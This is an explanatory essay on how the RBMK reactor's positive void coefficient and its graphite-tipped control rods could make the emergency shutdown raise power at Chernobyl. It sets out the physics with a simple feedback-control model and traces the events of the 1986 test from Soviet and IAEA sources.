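# Safety actions that reverse: the RBMK reactor's void and scram effects, and their lessons for learned controllers and AI systems

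## Feedback, its sign, and how a safety action can work backwards

A safety action is an intervention meant to lower a stated risk. Examples include shutting down a reactor, rolling back a faulty software release, filtering a robot's commands and penalising a language model in training for bad behaviour. Such actions usually help, though sometimes too little. Occasionally one raises the risk it was meant to lower. This is a reversal, and it may last a second or as long as the action does.

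The RBMK, the Soviet reactor type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, had two distinct flaws. Extra steam in its cooling water could speed up the chain reaction, which then made more steam. The rods that operators inserted in an emergency could also add to the reaction at first. These flaws need different repairs, but they are easy to confuse because both showed up as rising power. Control theory, the branch of engineering that uses measurement and correction to steer systems, offers a compact way to distinguish them. The same distinction applies to aircraft autopilots, trading software and AI systems.

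### Feedback, gain and stability

Feedback exists wherever two systems influence each other. *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook (Åström and Murray, 2008), gives the governor of a steam engine as an early example. When the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls flies apart and a linkage closes the throttle. The engine then slows and the balls come back together. A controller, such as the governor, measures a quantity, compares it with the desired value and acts on the difference, which engineers call the error. The gain is how strongly the controller responds to an error of a given size.

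The governor's feedback is negative, meaning that the response opposes the change. Positive feedback reinforces the change, as when someone turns up a microphone's amplifier too far and the speakers howl. A system is stable if bounded disturbances produce only bounded errors. In the simple model that follows, this is equivalent to disturbances dying out.

### One equation, two faults

The smallest model that shows both faults has one changing quantity and one input:

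dx/dt = ax + bu

Here x is the deviation from the desired value, for instance a reactor's surplus power. Without control, the deviation grows if a is positive and shrinks if a is negative. The control action is u, and b describes its effect on x. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2025) starts from the same equation and calls the sign of b the control direction. *A Nuclear Reactor* (Reisch, 2007) makes a similar distinction for commonly used reactors, between stabilising effects inside the fuel and the moderator, which would go into a, and the control rods, which act from outside and would go into b.

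Let the controller follow the plainest possible rule, u = −kx, where the gain k is positive. It pushes against the deviation, in proportion to its size. Putting the rule into the equation gives

dx/dt = (a − kb)x, so that x(t) = x(0)·e^((a − kb)t)

The disturbance dies out only if kb is greater than a.

Take a = 1 and k = 3. A disturbance left alone then grows 2.7-fold in each unit of time. If b = +1, the controller changes the rate to 1 − 3 = −2, and about 14% of the disturbance remains after one unit of time. If b = −1, the rate is 1 + 3 = +4, and the disturbance grows to about 55 times its original size in the same time. The same controller produces both results without malfunctioning. The table adds a doubled gain and a system that would settle by itself (a = −1).

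| System | Growth rate with no action | With k = 3 | With k = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = +1, b = +1 | +1 | −2 | −5 |
| a = +1, b = −1 | +1 | +4 | +7 |
| a = −1, b = +1 | −1 | −4 | −7 |
| a = −1, b = −1 | −1 | +2 | +5 |

A strong enough response can stabilize an unstable system, one with a positive a, as long as b is also positive. If b is negative, every increase in k makes matters worse, so the best setting for this controller is zero. In the bottom row, the disturbance would fade on its own, but the safety action makes it grow without limit.

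The RBMK's steam feedback resembles a positive a, and its emergency shutdown, or scram, resembles a b that is negative for a while.

### Why the two faults need different remedies

Engineers often work with unstable systems, sometimes by choice. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) describes the X-29, an experimental aircraft whose designers accepted instability for better aerodynamics. Stein compares such systems to a stick balanced upright on the hand. A shorter stick falls faster because the growth rate of its tilt is the square root of g/L, where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the stick's length. Flying the X-29 without automatic control would have been like balancing a stick one foot long. With its control system, the aircraft completed 374 test flights without incident.

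A controller can only hold an unstable system if it is fast enough. Stein's rule of thumb is that the range of frequencies over which the controller works reliably should be at least ten times the system's growth rate. For the X-29, the ratio was about seven to one (40 against 6 radians per second). No design team found a controller that met the usual stability margins, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption from them.

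A reversed control direction is, in theory, much easier to fix, by flipping the sign of the response. Coller (2024), in *The right way to ride the wrong bike*, discusses a bicycle with a gear that makes the front wheel turn opposite to the handlebar. Mathematically, the gear changes only a sign, and the bicycle is exactly as controllable as before. Yet its builder, Destin Sandlin, needed eight months of daily practice to ride it, because his lifelong reflexes steered it the wrong way. The fix is therefore easy only for a controller that has the correct sign and can act on it.

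Learning from data does not remove that requirement. *Neural Network-based Control Systems* (title shortened) gives a survey-like account of flight controllers in which a neural network estimates what the designer's rough model leaves out.

 

*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) treats the case where the missing part depends on the command itself, so that the command appears on both sides of its own equation. It derives the condition for a unique solution, which is that the designer's estimate of b must have the true sign and be more than half the true size. The scalar model shows why. If the computer solves for the command by repeated approximation, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 minus the ratio of the true b to the estimated b. With a true value of 1 and an estimate of 2, the error halves each round. With an estimate of −1 it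 doubles, and any other estimate with the wrong sign also makes it grow.

Stein's lecture, first given in 1989, treated the Chernobyl accident purely as an instability, with rods that went in at full speed but too late and with too little effect. In the model's terms, b was positive and the response too weak. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) adds that rods falling from the fully withdrawn position first strengthened the reaction in the lower part of the core. The diagnosis matters because more rods of the same construction would have been an improvement on Stein's account but could have added to the initial surge on the IAEA's.

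### Moving the wrong way first

An action can also move a system in the wrong direction before moving it in the right one. Control engineers call this an inverse response, and Åström and Murray illustrate it with a car in reverse. A driver who steers while backing up swings the front of the car out to the opposite side. In the textbook's simplified model, the middle of the car immediately starts moving sideways in the wrong direction. This sideways movement changes direction only after the car has backed up by the distance between its rear axle and its middle. For a car reversing at one metre per second, with its middle 1.5 metres ahead of the rear axle, that takes 1.5 seconds, and undoing the sideways shift takes another 1.5 seconds. Those three seconds matter when the car is close to an obstacle, such as a pillar beside the front wing.

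The scalar model can show a crude version of this. Keep a = 1 and k = 3, but let b be −1 for the first half unit of time and +1 from then on. The disturbance first grows at a rate of +4, reaching 7.4 times its starting size, and then shrinks at a rate of −2. At time 1 it is exactly as large as it would have been with no action. By time 2 it has fallen to about a third of its starting size, whereas with no action it would have grown more than sevenfold. Anyone who judged the action at time 2 would call it a success. But suppose something breaks when the disturbance reaches five times its starting size. The break then comes at time 1.6 without the action and at time 0.4 with it, before the recovery can begin.

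Instability and inverse response are therefore worst together. Instability sets a minimum speed for the controller, which must act before the disturbance outgrows it, and inverse response sets a maximum, because a very quick controller reacts to its own wrong-way effect. Åström and Murray calculate how far apart these limits must be for a reasonable margin. The wrong-way period, measured as for the car, should last no more than about a sixth of the time the disturbance takes to grow 2.7-fold. A pure delay, during which the action has no effect, may last about twice as long as the wrong-way period.

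A bicycle that Richard Klein and his students built in 1986 has both problems. It steers with the rear wheel, and Coller recounts that hundreds of people tried to ride it along a set path for a prize that had reached $5,000 by 2006. Only one of them had even managed to stay upright before the autumn of 2009. Klein let riders choose which way the handlebar turned the wheel, so a wrong sign was not the obstacle. Steering a bicycle pushes it sideways through two effects, one proportional to its speed and the other to the square of its speed. These effects add up on an ordinary bicycle but mostly oppose each other on Klein's. Coller eventually showed that a person of modest athletic ability can ride it by going slowly and using the effect proportional to speed.

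The remedies also differ. Åström and Murray point out that sensors and actuators (the parts that carry out a controller's commands) don't affect how fast a system runs away by itself, and that only redesigning the system can change this. An inverse response depends on where the sensors and actuators are placed, so engineers can sometimes remove it by moving them or adding others. For the RBMK, this suggests changing the core to deal with the steam feedback and the rods to deal with the scram.

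### What "always reduces risk" has to specify

The useful standard for judging a reversal is what would have happened at the same moment without the action. If a and b both equal 1 in the model and k = 0.5, the disturbance grows at a rate of +0.5, but it would have grown at +1 without the action. The action has slowed the growth without stopping it, so it has failed but not reversed. Rising risk after a safety action is therefore poor evidence of a reversal by itself. Falling risk does not rule one out either. With a = −1, b = −1 and k = 0.5, the disturbance dies away, but more slowly than it would have without the action.

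A claim that an action always reduces risk must also specify which risk. In the example of the reversing car, a sensor at the rear wheels would not detect the wrong-way movement. An engineer using that sensor would correctly report that steering has no inverse response there, even if the front wing was about to hit the pillar.

The claim must also include the range of states over which it holds. Real actions have a maximum strength, and Stein stresses that an unstable system under bounded control is stable only locally. If u in the model cannot exceed 3 in either direction, with a = b = 1, the controller can correct a deviation of 2 but not one of 4, which grows even under full correction. Acting is still better than doing nothing, so the controller would fulfil a promise to reduce risk relative to inaction, but not a promise to restore safety.

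The direction of an action's effect can change with the state of the system. In the RBMK, the sign of the steam effect depended on what was in the core. Berger and colleagues construct a system in which the sign depends on the size of the input. An input of size v has an effect proportional to v·sin(ln(1 + v)), which changes sign at about 22 and again at about 534. Tests with inputs up to 20 would all find the same control direction, but an input of 100 would push the other way. The example may seem artificial, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, because they only set out to prove that a system can exist in which a suitably designed feedback and its exact opposite both bring the deviation to zero. But it shows that small tests cannot establish the direction of a large intervention unless something is known about how the system responds to inputs of intermediate size.

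Finally, the claim needs a time limit, which must be based on when the harm would occur. In the example with the switching sign, the action does reduce the disturbance by time 2, but that is too late if the equipment breaks at time 0.4.

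## How boiling water could speed up the RBMK's chain reaction

In the scalar model, a is the rate at which a deviation grows when nobody acts on it. Steam in the RBMK's cooling water could make this rate positive. According to Afanasieva, Burlakov and colleagues (1993), investigators of the Chernobyl accident focused particularly on the positive void coefficient and the behaviour of the shutdown system. The void coefficient determined how much reactivity a shutdown might have to remove, and it depended on what the operators and designers had left in the core.

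### Reactivity and late neutrons

A uranium-235 nucleus that absorbs a neutron usually splits and releases two or three new neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Power holds steady when k is 1. Reactivity, defined as (k − 1)/k, measures how far k is from 1. It is positive when power grows and negative when power falls. Its values are small. For example, a k of 1.005 gives a reactivity of about 0.5%.

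Most of the new neutrons, called prompt neutrons, appear at once. A small share, called beta, comes from the decay of fission fragments and arrives seconds or even a minute later. While reactivity stays well below one beta, the prompt neutrons cannot sustain the reaction without the delayed ones, so power changes slowly enough to control. Above one beta, prompt neutrons alone can make the power grow, which is why engineers measure reactivity in units of beta. Suppose beta is 0.5% and a generation of prompt neutrons lasts a thousandth of a second, which is roughly right for a graphite reactor. At a reactivity of two beta, power then grows at a rate of (0.010 − 0.005)/0.001 = 5 per second, or about 150-fold in one second.

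Beta shrinks as a core ages, because the plutonium that builds up in used fuel releases fewer delayed neutrons than uranium. The IAEA gives calculated steam effects both as plain reactivity and in betas, and the ratio of the two puts beta at about 0.65% for a fresh RBMK core and 0.5% for one in long-run operation. A given amount of added reactivity was therefore more dangerous in an old core.

### Why steam helped the reaction

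Fission releases neutrons that move too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently, so a moderator slows them through collisions. In most Western power reactors, the water that cools the fuel is also the moderator. If the water boils, fewer neutrons slow down and the reaction weakens.

RBMK designers used graphite as the moderator. The water only had to carry away heat, and it boiled at about 70 atmospheres as it rose past the fuel in some 1,660 vertical tubes. No other power reactor in the world combines graphite moderation with water cooling, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*. Water absorbs some neutrons, however, and steam at that pressure is about 20 times less dense, so it absorbs far fewer. This produced a loop:

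1. Power rises slightly and the fuel gives the water more heat.
2. More water boils, which increases the void fraction, the share of the coolant's volume that is steam.
3. The thinner coolant absorbs fewer neutrons.
4. The graphite is still in place and slows the spared neutrons, and more of them split uranium.
5. Reactivity goes up, power rises further, and the loop begins again.

Water also slowed some neutrons in the RBMK, so boiling had opposing effects on reactivity. The net effect depended on how many other neutron absorbers were in the core. If there were many, they were likely to capture the neutrons that the water no longer absorbed, and the loss of slowing could dominate. If there were few, those neutrons were more likely to reach the fuel.

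### The void coefficient and the power coefficient

The void coefficient is the change in reactivity per unit increase in void fraction. It describes only part of the feedback loop, which also depends on how much steam a given rise in power produces and what else changes when power rises. Hotter fuel, for example, captures more neutrons without splitting, which lowers reactivity almost immediately. Hotter graphite raises reactivity in a well-used core, but graphite warms slowly.

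The power coefficient is the combined effect of all these changes per unit change in power. Its fast part, which excludes the graphite's effect, determines whether a sudden rise in power causes a further rise. A reactor can therefore have a positive void coefficient and still be stable if the fuel's opposing temperature effect is stronger.

A 1991 report by a Soviet commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg, reprinted by the IAEA, collected measurements of both coefficients. As the void effect rose from slightly negative to about +5 beta, the fast power coefficient rose from −0.0004 to +0.00006 beta per megawatt. In a reactor rated at 3,200 megawatts of heat, a rise of 100 megawatts would have removed 0.04 beta at the lower coefficient and added 0.006 beta at the higher one. The IAEA's advisers wrote that the fast power coefficient stayed negative in normal operation, but the commission's figures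 show that it was slightly positive in cores with the largest void effect.

These measurements come from reactors running above half power. For lower powers, the commission found neither calculations nor experimental data on the void coefficient, although its bibliography lists a 1974 Leningrad report based on operation at 45%. This was a serious gap, because a little extra steam displaces much more water when there is hardly any steam already. If water is 20 times as dense as steam and both move up the tube at the same speed, going from no steam to 1% steam by mass raises the void fraction by 17 percentage points. Going from 14% to 15% raises it by only about 1.4 points.

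An RBMK running at low power with strong pumping was close to the first of those conditions, because its water was only just below boiling and contained almost no steam. A power coefficient near zero at half power was therefore no evidence that the reactor was safe at 6% of full power, roughly the level at which Chernobyl's Unit 4 was running before the accident. By then, Unit 4's void and power coefficients were both positive.

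### A sign that changed as the core aged

A fresh RBMK core contained more uranium-235 than the reaction needed. To hold the reaction back, engineers put fixed boron absorbers into some fuel channels and removed them as the fuel burned. Measurements at three reactors, all with fuel enriched to 1.8% uranium-235, show how this changed the void effect. The figures are scaled to a change from all water to all steam.

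| Reactor | Added absorbers, early | Void effect, early | Added absorbers, later | Void effect, later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leningrad 1 | 211 | −0.22 beta | 32 | +5.1 beta |
| Chernobyl 1 | 215 | −0.16 beta | 39 | +4.9 beta |
| Chernobyl 2 | 179 | −0.38 beta | 40 | +5.3 beta |

Post-accident calculations cited by the IAEA give +4 to +5 beta for losing all the water, which agrees with the later values. For fresh fuel they give −2 beta, much more negative than the measurements. Either way, an engineer who had tested only a new reactor would have found that steam slightly weakened the reaction.

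Burnup, the energy already drawn from the fuel, made the void effect more positive. The Soviet commission attributed the high positive values to a wish for large burnups, which made the fuel economical. Higher enrichment allows more absorbers to stay in the core, so water accounts for a smaller share of the absorption. In 1976 the Soviet authorities decided to raise enrichment to 2% to make the reactors more stable, and the newer units started with this fuel. But once each fuel assembly had delivered 1,100 to 1,200 megawatt-days, the void effect again approached +5 beta, even with the authorised number of control rods in the core. In April 1986 the fuel at Chernobyl 4 averaged about 1,180 megawatt-days per assembly, and one added absorber remained.

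Control rods absorb neutrons too. The operating reactivity margin (ORM) is the absorbing power of the rods still in the core, expressed as a number of standard rods. When operators withdrew rods, the ORM fell and the void coefficient rose. The rules called for an ORM of 26 to 30 rods in steady operation at full power. Running below 26 required the chief engineer's permission, and at 15 operators had to shut the reactor down immediately. Operators thought these limits kept enough rods available to even out the power across the core. According to the IAEA, they did not know that the ORM also affected the void coefficient. The computer that calculated the ORM was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a value.

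The designers had misjudged the direction of the effect. The worst accident they analysed was the rupture of a large pipe that fed water to the core. In their calculation, reactivity rose to +2 beta as the water thinned, then fell, and was negative by the time all the water had gone. By this calculation the reactor would shut itself down, so they did not study how to shut it down after a leak. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 gave +5 beta for a core with no water. Even the original curve should have worried the designers, because its peak was twice the level at which the chain reaction can grow without delayed neutrons.

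Sources disagree about what void coefficient the designers expected in normal operation. The IAEA's advisers report that the design documents gave a negative one for both fresh and long-run cores, while the Soviet commission wrote that the designers had expected a high positive one. The commission blamed the poor analysis partly on outdated Soviet computers, since three-dimensional models that combined the neutrons and the water became available only shortly before 1986. But measurements of the void effect had begun at Leningrad in 1973, and in 1980 the reactor's own design institute listed burnup and a falling ORM among the factors that made the coefficients more positive. The commission concluded that designers, plant operators and the regulator had all failed to give the measurements proper weight.

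### Xenon and a core that acted like several reactors

Xenon-135, which forms mainly from the decay of the fission product iodine-135, absorbs neutrons very strongly. During steady operation, neutrons and radioactive decay destroy it as fast as it forms. When operators lower the power, fewer neutrons destroy xenon, but the iodine already in the fuel continues to decay into it. Xenon therefore builds up for several hours and lowers reactivity, so operators have to pull out control rods to keep the reactor running.

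The IAEA's record of 25 April 1986 shows this effect. Operators at Chernobyl 4 began reducing power at 01:06, when the ORM was 31 rods, and soon halved the power. By 07:10 the margin was 13.2 rods, below the shutdown limit, but the computer had left out twelve automatic rods, so the true value may have been higher. The margin had recovered to 26 rods by 23:10, when a further power reduction started the process again.

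When RBMK operators withdrew a rod to offset xenon, as was routine, they also removed an absorber that had been limiting the steam feedback. Low power therefore made the reactor less stable directly, because a little extra steam displaced more water than at higher power, and indirectly, because xenon led operators to withdraw rods.

The core was also large, 7 metres high and 11.8 metres across, so a neutron born in one part rarely affected a distant part. A layer of the core only 0.7 to 2 metres thick, depending on its condition, could sustain a chain reaction by itself. A single x for the whole reactor, as in the scalar model, therefore cannot represent differences between regions. One region could heat up, boil more and gain reactivity while another cooled, with little change in the total.

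Measurements showed that the steam feedback sped up these imbalances. When the void effect reached about +5 beta, a side-to-side power tilt developed across the core in about three minutes. The commission called such a reactor unstable and difficult to control.

Operators had the least help at low power. The local automatic control system, which used detectors inside the core, worked only above 10% of full power. Below that, operators relied on detectors outside the core. These were all at mid-height, so they could not distinguish a power peak near the top from one near the bottom. The IAEA notes that an operator might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour in these conditions. Just before the accident, the upper and lower halves of Unit 4's core were running almost independently, with a xenon-rich zone between them.

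### Leningrad, 1975

On 30 November 1975, an accident at Leningrad 1, the first RBMK of its series, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The staff had been running the reactor with an operational reactivity margin (ORM) well below 15 rods. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel.

The Soviet commission doubted this, mainly because a faulty tube would hardly have called for the measures that followed. In May 1976 the ministry responsible for the reactor's design set up a group to revise the basic safety requirements. The resolution that created the group discussed the reactivity released when steam replaces water. It also recorded the view of the Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific leader, that the reactor needed an additional and faster shutdown system. The group recommended further calculations and tests of the emergency system, but nobody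 had carried out its recommendations by the time of the Chernobyl accident.

This evidence is circumstantial, since it relies on inferring the cause of an accident from the remedies proposed afterwards. A second Soviet report in the same IAEA volume offers some support. It describes two incidents at unnamed plants in which fuel channels were almost totally destroyed, and it lists local power tilting among the causes. The IAEA's advisers concluded more cautiously that the Leningrad event showed, in retrospect, that local reactivity feedback could damage the reactor. The operators at Chernobyl did not know what had happened at Leningrad or why.

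### How much instability a controller can hold

Stein used Chernobyl to illustrate a limit that applies to every feedback controller. The limit concerns sensitivity, written S, which is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance compared with having no feedback. An S of 0.5 means that the controller halves the disturbance, and an S of 2 means that it doubles it. S depends on ω, the frequency of the disturbance. In the 1940s the engineer Hendrik Bode found that the logarithm of S, added up over all frequencies, has a fixed total for a stable system. A later extension covers unstable ones:

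∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0, if the system is stable without control

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π · Σ Re(p), if it is unstable

Here j is the imaginary unit, and the sum runs over the unstable modes, each growing at rate Re(p). The scalar model has a single mode with p = a. The logarithm is negative where the controller suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. The two must balance in a stable system, but in an unstable one amplification must exceed suppression by an amount that grows with the speed of the instability. No choice of controller can change that amount. Stein compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

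Real equipment responds reliably only up to some frequency Ω, so nearly all the amplification has to fit below it. Spreading it evenly gives the smallest possible peak, e^(πp/Ω), where p is the growth rate. If Ω is ten times the growth rate, the controller amplifies disturbances by a factor of at least 1.37. The minimum factor rises to 2.8 if Ω is three times the growth rate, and to 23 if the two are equal.

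From the final power rise at Chernobyl, Stein estimated a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second. He compared this to balancing a stick about ten feet long, which a person can do, so the speed of the instability did not by itself put the reactor beyond control. The estimate does not isolate the steam feedback because, according to the IAEA, the emergency rods were already moving during those last seconds and also adding reactivity.

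The greater difficulty was that the controller had limited strength. Stein's point that bounded control stabilises an unstable system only locally becomes a formula in the scalar model. Let a and b be positive, and let the control effort u lie between −U and +U. The strongest response to a positive deviation is u = −U, which gives

dx/dt = ax − bU

The deviation shrinks only if ax is less than bU. The same holds for negative deviations with the signs reversed, so the system can recover only from

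|x| < bU/a

The recoverable region doubles if the controller is twice as strong and halves if the instability is twice as fast. Small disturbances don't show where the boundary of this region is, because a well-designed controller brings all disturbances inside it back to zero.

Slow action shrinks the region further. The RBMK's emergency rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. If the effort in the model rises linearly from zero to U over a time T, the boundary is bU/a multiplied by (1 − e^(−aT))/(aT). With a = 1.5 per second and T = 18 seconds, the boundary is about 1/27 of its value for an instant response. After the accident, a Soviet state committee argued in information prepared for the IAEA in August 1986 that the large number of rods made up for their slow movement. In this example, compensating for the slow movement would take 27 times as much total absorbing power.

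A reactor does not follow the model exactly, because rods change how fast power grows rather than subtracting power directly. The practical comparison is between the reactivity that steam can add and what the rods can remove in the same time. Steam could add up to about 5 beta. In calculations that the IAEA reprints, an emergency shutdown with the ORM at 15 rods removed less than 1 beta in its first six seconds.

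Stein's argument about bounded control is sound, but he got several details about Chernobyl wrong. He relied on 1986 seminar notes by Herbert Kouts, who later chaired the IAEA advisory group that corrected much of the early account. Stein suggested that steam strengthened the reaction because water is the better moderator. Water is the better moderator, but losing a moderator weakens a chain reaction, so the reaction must have strengthened because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water. He also gave the minimum ORM as 30 rods, but the shutdown limit was 15 at the time and rose to 30 only after the accident.

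Stein also wrote that the operating rules prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts, and he criticised the designers for relying on written rules without hardware to enforce them. The IAEA found that no such rule existed in 1986, which strengthens the criticism of the designers and weakens the case against the operators. Stein believed that the plant would have survived if the operators had not disabled automatic shutdown signals. The IAEA's advisers thought that the shutdown signal from the turbines might just have destroyed the reactor a little earlier, because it would have inserted the same rods.

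The operators had withdrawn rods in response to xenon, which shrank the recoverable region in two ways before the test began. With few absorbers left in the core, the steam feedback was stronger, which corresponds to a larger a. The rods that could have countered it were also at the very edge of the core, where even soundly designed rods remove little reactivity in the first part of their travel.

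## Why the RBMK's emergency shutdown could first raise power

The RBMK's rods started slowly from the edge of the core, and in the first metre or so of their travel they also pushed water, which absorbs neutrons, out of the bottom of the core. In some conditions, the loss of this water had a larger effect than the absorber the rods brought in at the top.

### Absorber, graphite and water

Unit 4 at Chernobyl had 211 control rods. All but 24 short ones entered the core from above, each in its own channel of cooling water. The working part of a typical rod was a five-metre neutron absorber. A graphite cylinder called a displacer hung below the absorber on a connecting piece called a telescope. Only the twelve rods used for automatic control had no displacer.

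The graphite displacer kept water from filling the space left by a withdrawn control rod. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so this widened the difference in absorption between an inserted rod and a withdrawn one, which made each rod a stronger control.

But the displacer was shorter than the core. The World Nuclear Association gives its length as 4.5 metres, while the core was 7 metres high. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its displacer sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

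After a shutdown signal, the rods moved down at 0.4 metres per second. The IAEA attributes this low speed mainly to the narrow channels, where the water slowed the rods like the fluid in a damper. The dimensions and speed give the following timetable for one rod starting from the top.

| Height above the bottom of the core | In the channel before the signal | What arrives, and when |
| --- | --- | --- |
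| 6 m | Water | Absorber after 2.5 s |
| 3.5 m | Graphite | Water after 5.6 s, absorber after 8.8 s |
| 1 m | Water | Graphite after 0.6 s, water after 11.9 s, absorber after 15 s |

Near the top of the core, the descending rod reduced reactivity as intended. In the middle, it reduced reactivity slightly even before the absorber arrived, because water replaced graphite. One metre from the bottom, the rod took less than a second to displace the water, a weak absorber, but its strong absorber took another fourteen seconds to arrive.

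### When the bottom outweighs the top

Whether the whole core gains or loses reactivity depends on where the neutrons are. For small changes, reactor physicists weight each change in absorption by roughly the square of the local neutron flux, a measure of how many neutrons pass through that place. Let G, W and A be the absorption per metre of channel filled with graphite, water and absorber, and let φ be the flux at a given height. If a fully withdrawn rod moves down by a short distance d, the change in reactivity is proportional to

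d · [(W − G)·(φ²(1.25 m) − φ²(5.75 m)) − (A − W)·φ²(7 m)]

The last term is the effect of the absorber entering at the top, which is small because the flux at the edge is small. The other term is the net effect at the two ends of the displacer. Graphite replaces water at the lower end and water replaces graphite at the upper end, so the two effects cancel if the flux is equal at both.

Some made-up numbers show how delicate the balance is. Let W − G be 1 and A − W be 10, and let the flux at the edge be a tenth of its value further in. With equal flux at both ends of the displacer, the bracket is −0.10 and the rod starts to shut the reactor down. If the flux is 10% higher at the lower end than at the upper end, the bracket is +0.11. If it is 10% higher at the upper end, the bracket is −0.31. The same rod movement can therefore raise or lower reactivity, depending on the vertical distribution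 of power, which the operators could not see at low power.

The distribution also changes once the rods start to move. Absorber entering the top lowers the flux there, while graphite entering the bottom raises it, so the next few centimetres of travel are more harmful. The averaging in the formula also becomes less useful in a core whose halves were running almost independently, because the lower half received only the graphite. The IAEA's advisers wrote that the lower part could then start a growing chain reaction of its own, and that the power would shift downwards whatever its earlier distribution.

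After a rod had travelled 1.25 metres, which took about three seconds, no water remained below its displacer, so the displacer could add no more reactivity. A reactor that survived the surge would eventually have shut down as the absorbers went deeper. This is an inverse response, like that of a reversing car, but the reactor was also unstable.

### The condition that nobody could read

The operating reactivity margin (ORM) largely determined how many rods started from the dangerous position. A Soviet study after the accident, cited by N. A. Shteynberg's commission, calculated the effect of an emergency shutdown at three ORM values. At a margin of about 30 rods, made up of roughly 100 rods each lowered 1.4 metres, the shutdown reduced reactivity strongly. At 15 rods, it reduced reactivity by less than one beta in six seconds. At 7 rods, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

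The rods' geometry explains most of this. A rod already 1.4 metres down has no water below its displacer, and the tip of its absorber is in a region with more neutrons. When the operators pulled a rod to the top, a column of water returned at the bottom and the absorber moved away from that region.

The ORM was a poor measure of this danger because it is a sum. Fifteen rods fully inserted and all the others fully withdrawn would give a margin of about 15, but would leave a column of water under almost every displacer. The IAEA reports that the staff believed any arrangement was safe as long as the total stayed above the limit, which it calls far from true. The advisers came to doubt that the ORM was a suitable safety measure.

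Operators could not easily find the ORM anyway. Unless they waited for the computer, they had to read the depth of each partly inserted rod, correct for an uneven scale and add up the results. The operating procedures did not list the ORM among the important parameters to control at every power level. No alarm sounded when it fell too low, and the automatic protection system did not account for it. Soviet rules required warning and emergency signals for parameters that approached dangerous limits, but the designers had not treated the ORM as one of these.

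The written rule required a shutdown when the margin fell to 15 rods. Operators normally did this by inserting all the rods, which still reduced power at that margin, though weakly. If an operator delayed while xenon built up and withdrew more rods to compensate, inserting them all would first raise power, so obeying the rule late could be worse than disregarding it for a while longer.

The commission also described how a reactor could reach this state without any mistake by the staff. A reactor could be running at full power, with a permitted margin of 26 rods, when a fault elsewhere in the plant triggered an automatic reduction to 200–300 megawatts. About an hour later, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 rods. Any shutdown after that, automatic or manual, could have led to a similar accident.

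### The night of the test

The test on 26 April concerned a safety feature. If the plant lost its outside electricity supply, the turbine and generator would keep spinning for a while, and the designers wanted to use that energy to run cooling pumps. Unit 4 had entered service in December 1983 without a successful test of this feature. Earlier tests at the plant had shown that the generator's voltage control needed improvement.

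The operators had planned to do the test during a shutdown for maintenance, but the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone it. The reactor stayed at half power for most of 25 April. At 00:28 on 26 April, while the operators were switching between two automatic control systems, power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30 or less. The 1986 account called this an operator error, but the commission could not establish the cause.

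This drop was a major reason the rods ended up in their dangerous position. Xenon was accumulating, so the operators had to withdraw more rods to bring power back up. They reached 200 megawatts shortly after 01:00 but could not get to the planned 700, so they decided to carry out the test at the lower level.

The plant's computer stored the state of the reactor at 01:22:30, but nobody in the control room saw a calculated ORM. Engineers at the Smolensk plant worked it out from the magnetic tape after the accident. The commission gives it as 8 rods. A second Soviet report, by a working group under A. A. Abagyan, gives 6 to 8 rods using the real vertical distribution of power, but only 1.9 using the standard distribution assumed in the software. Even if the operators had received a reading promptly, it could have been wrong by a factor of three or four.

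The test began when the operators closed the turbine's steam valves. The table shows how far the rods would have moved at their nominal speed by each later point.

| Time | Event | Nominal rod travel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 01:23:04 | The turbine's steam valves close and four of the eight pumps begin to slow down | – |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button | 0 m |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms report that power is above 530 megawatts and rising too fast | 1.2 m |
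| 01:23:47 | Flow drops by 40% in the pumps that are not part of the test | 2.8 m |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm reports a pressure rise around the core, a sign of a broken fuel channel | 3.6 m |

The alarms at 01:23:43 came almost exactly when the displacers would have finished pushing the water out of the bottom of the core. The operating log for 01:24 records severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom. According to the commission, they had jammed about halfway. With the rods at that depth, the lowest two metres of their channels contained graphite and no absorber.

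Nobody has established why the operator pressed the button. During the 36 seconds after the steam valves closed, water flow through the core fell by 10–15%, which produced some extra steam. In both Soviet and American calculations, this steam added negligible reactivity. The commission saw no rise in power in the records and nothing that required intervention, and it concluded that pressing the button started the accident.

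In the commission's reconstruction, the surge in the lower core then overheated fuel in a limited region. The fuel broke apart and came into direct contact with water, producing steam that increased reactivity and burst some of the channels. The space around the core could withstand two burst channels at once, but the commission thought three or four were enough to destroy the reactor. As the damage spread, the cooling circuit lost pressure and its water turned to steam throughout the core, which produced the full void effect. The World Nuclear Association puts the final power at about 100 times the reactor's rated capacity.

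### What the calculations can and cannot reproduce

Abagyan's working group compared three computer models of the first seconds. The models came from the Kurchatov Institute, from the institute that had designed the reactor, and from an institute for nuclear plant operation working with researchers in Kiev. Each simulated the behaviour of neutrons in three dimensions together with the flow and boiling of the water. The teams reconstructed the core from the data stored at 01:22:30 and modelled the insertion of all the rods.

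In all three models, reactivity falls for about one second. Power then moves to the bottom of the core, and both reactivity and total power start to rise. The size of the surge differs widely among the models.

| Model | Peak power relative to the start | Peak if the start is 200 MW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design institute | 3.5 times | 700 MW |
| Operation institute and Kiev | About 9 times | 1,800 MW |
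| Kurchatov Institute | About 80 times | 16,000 MW |

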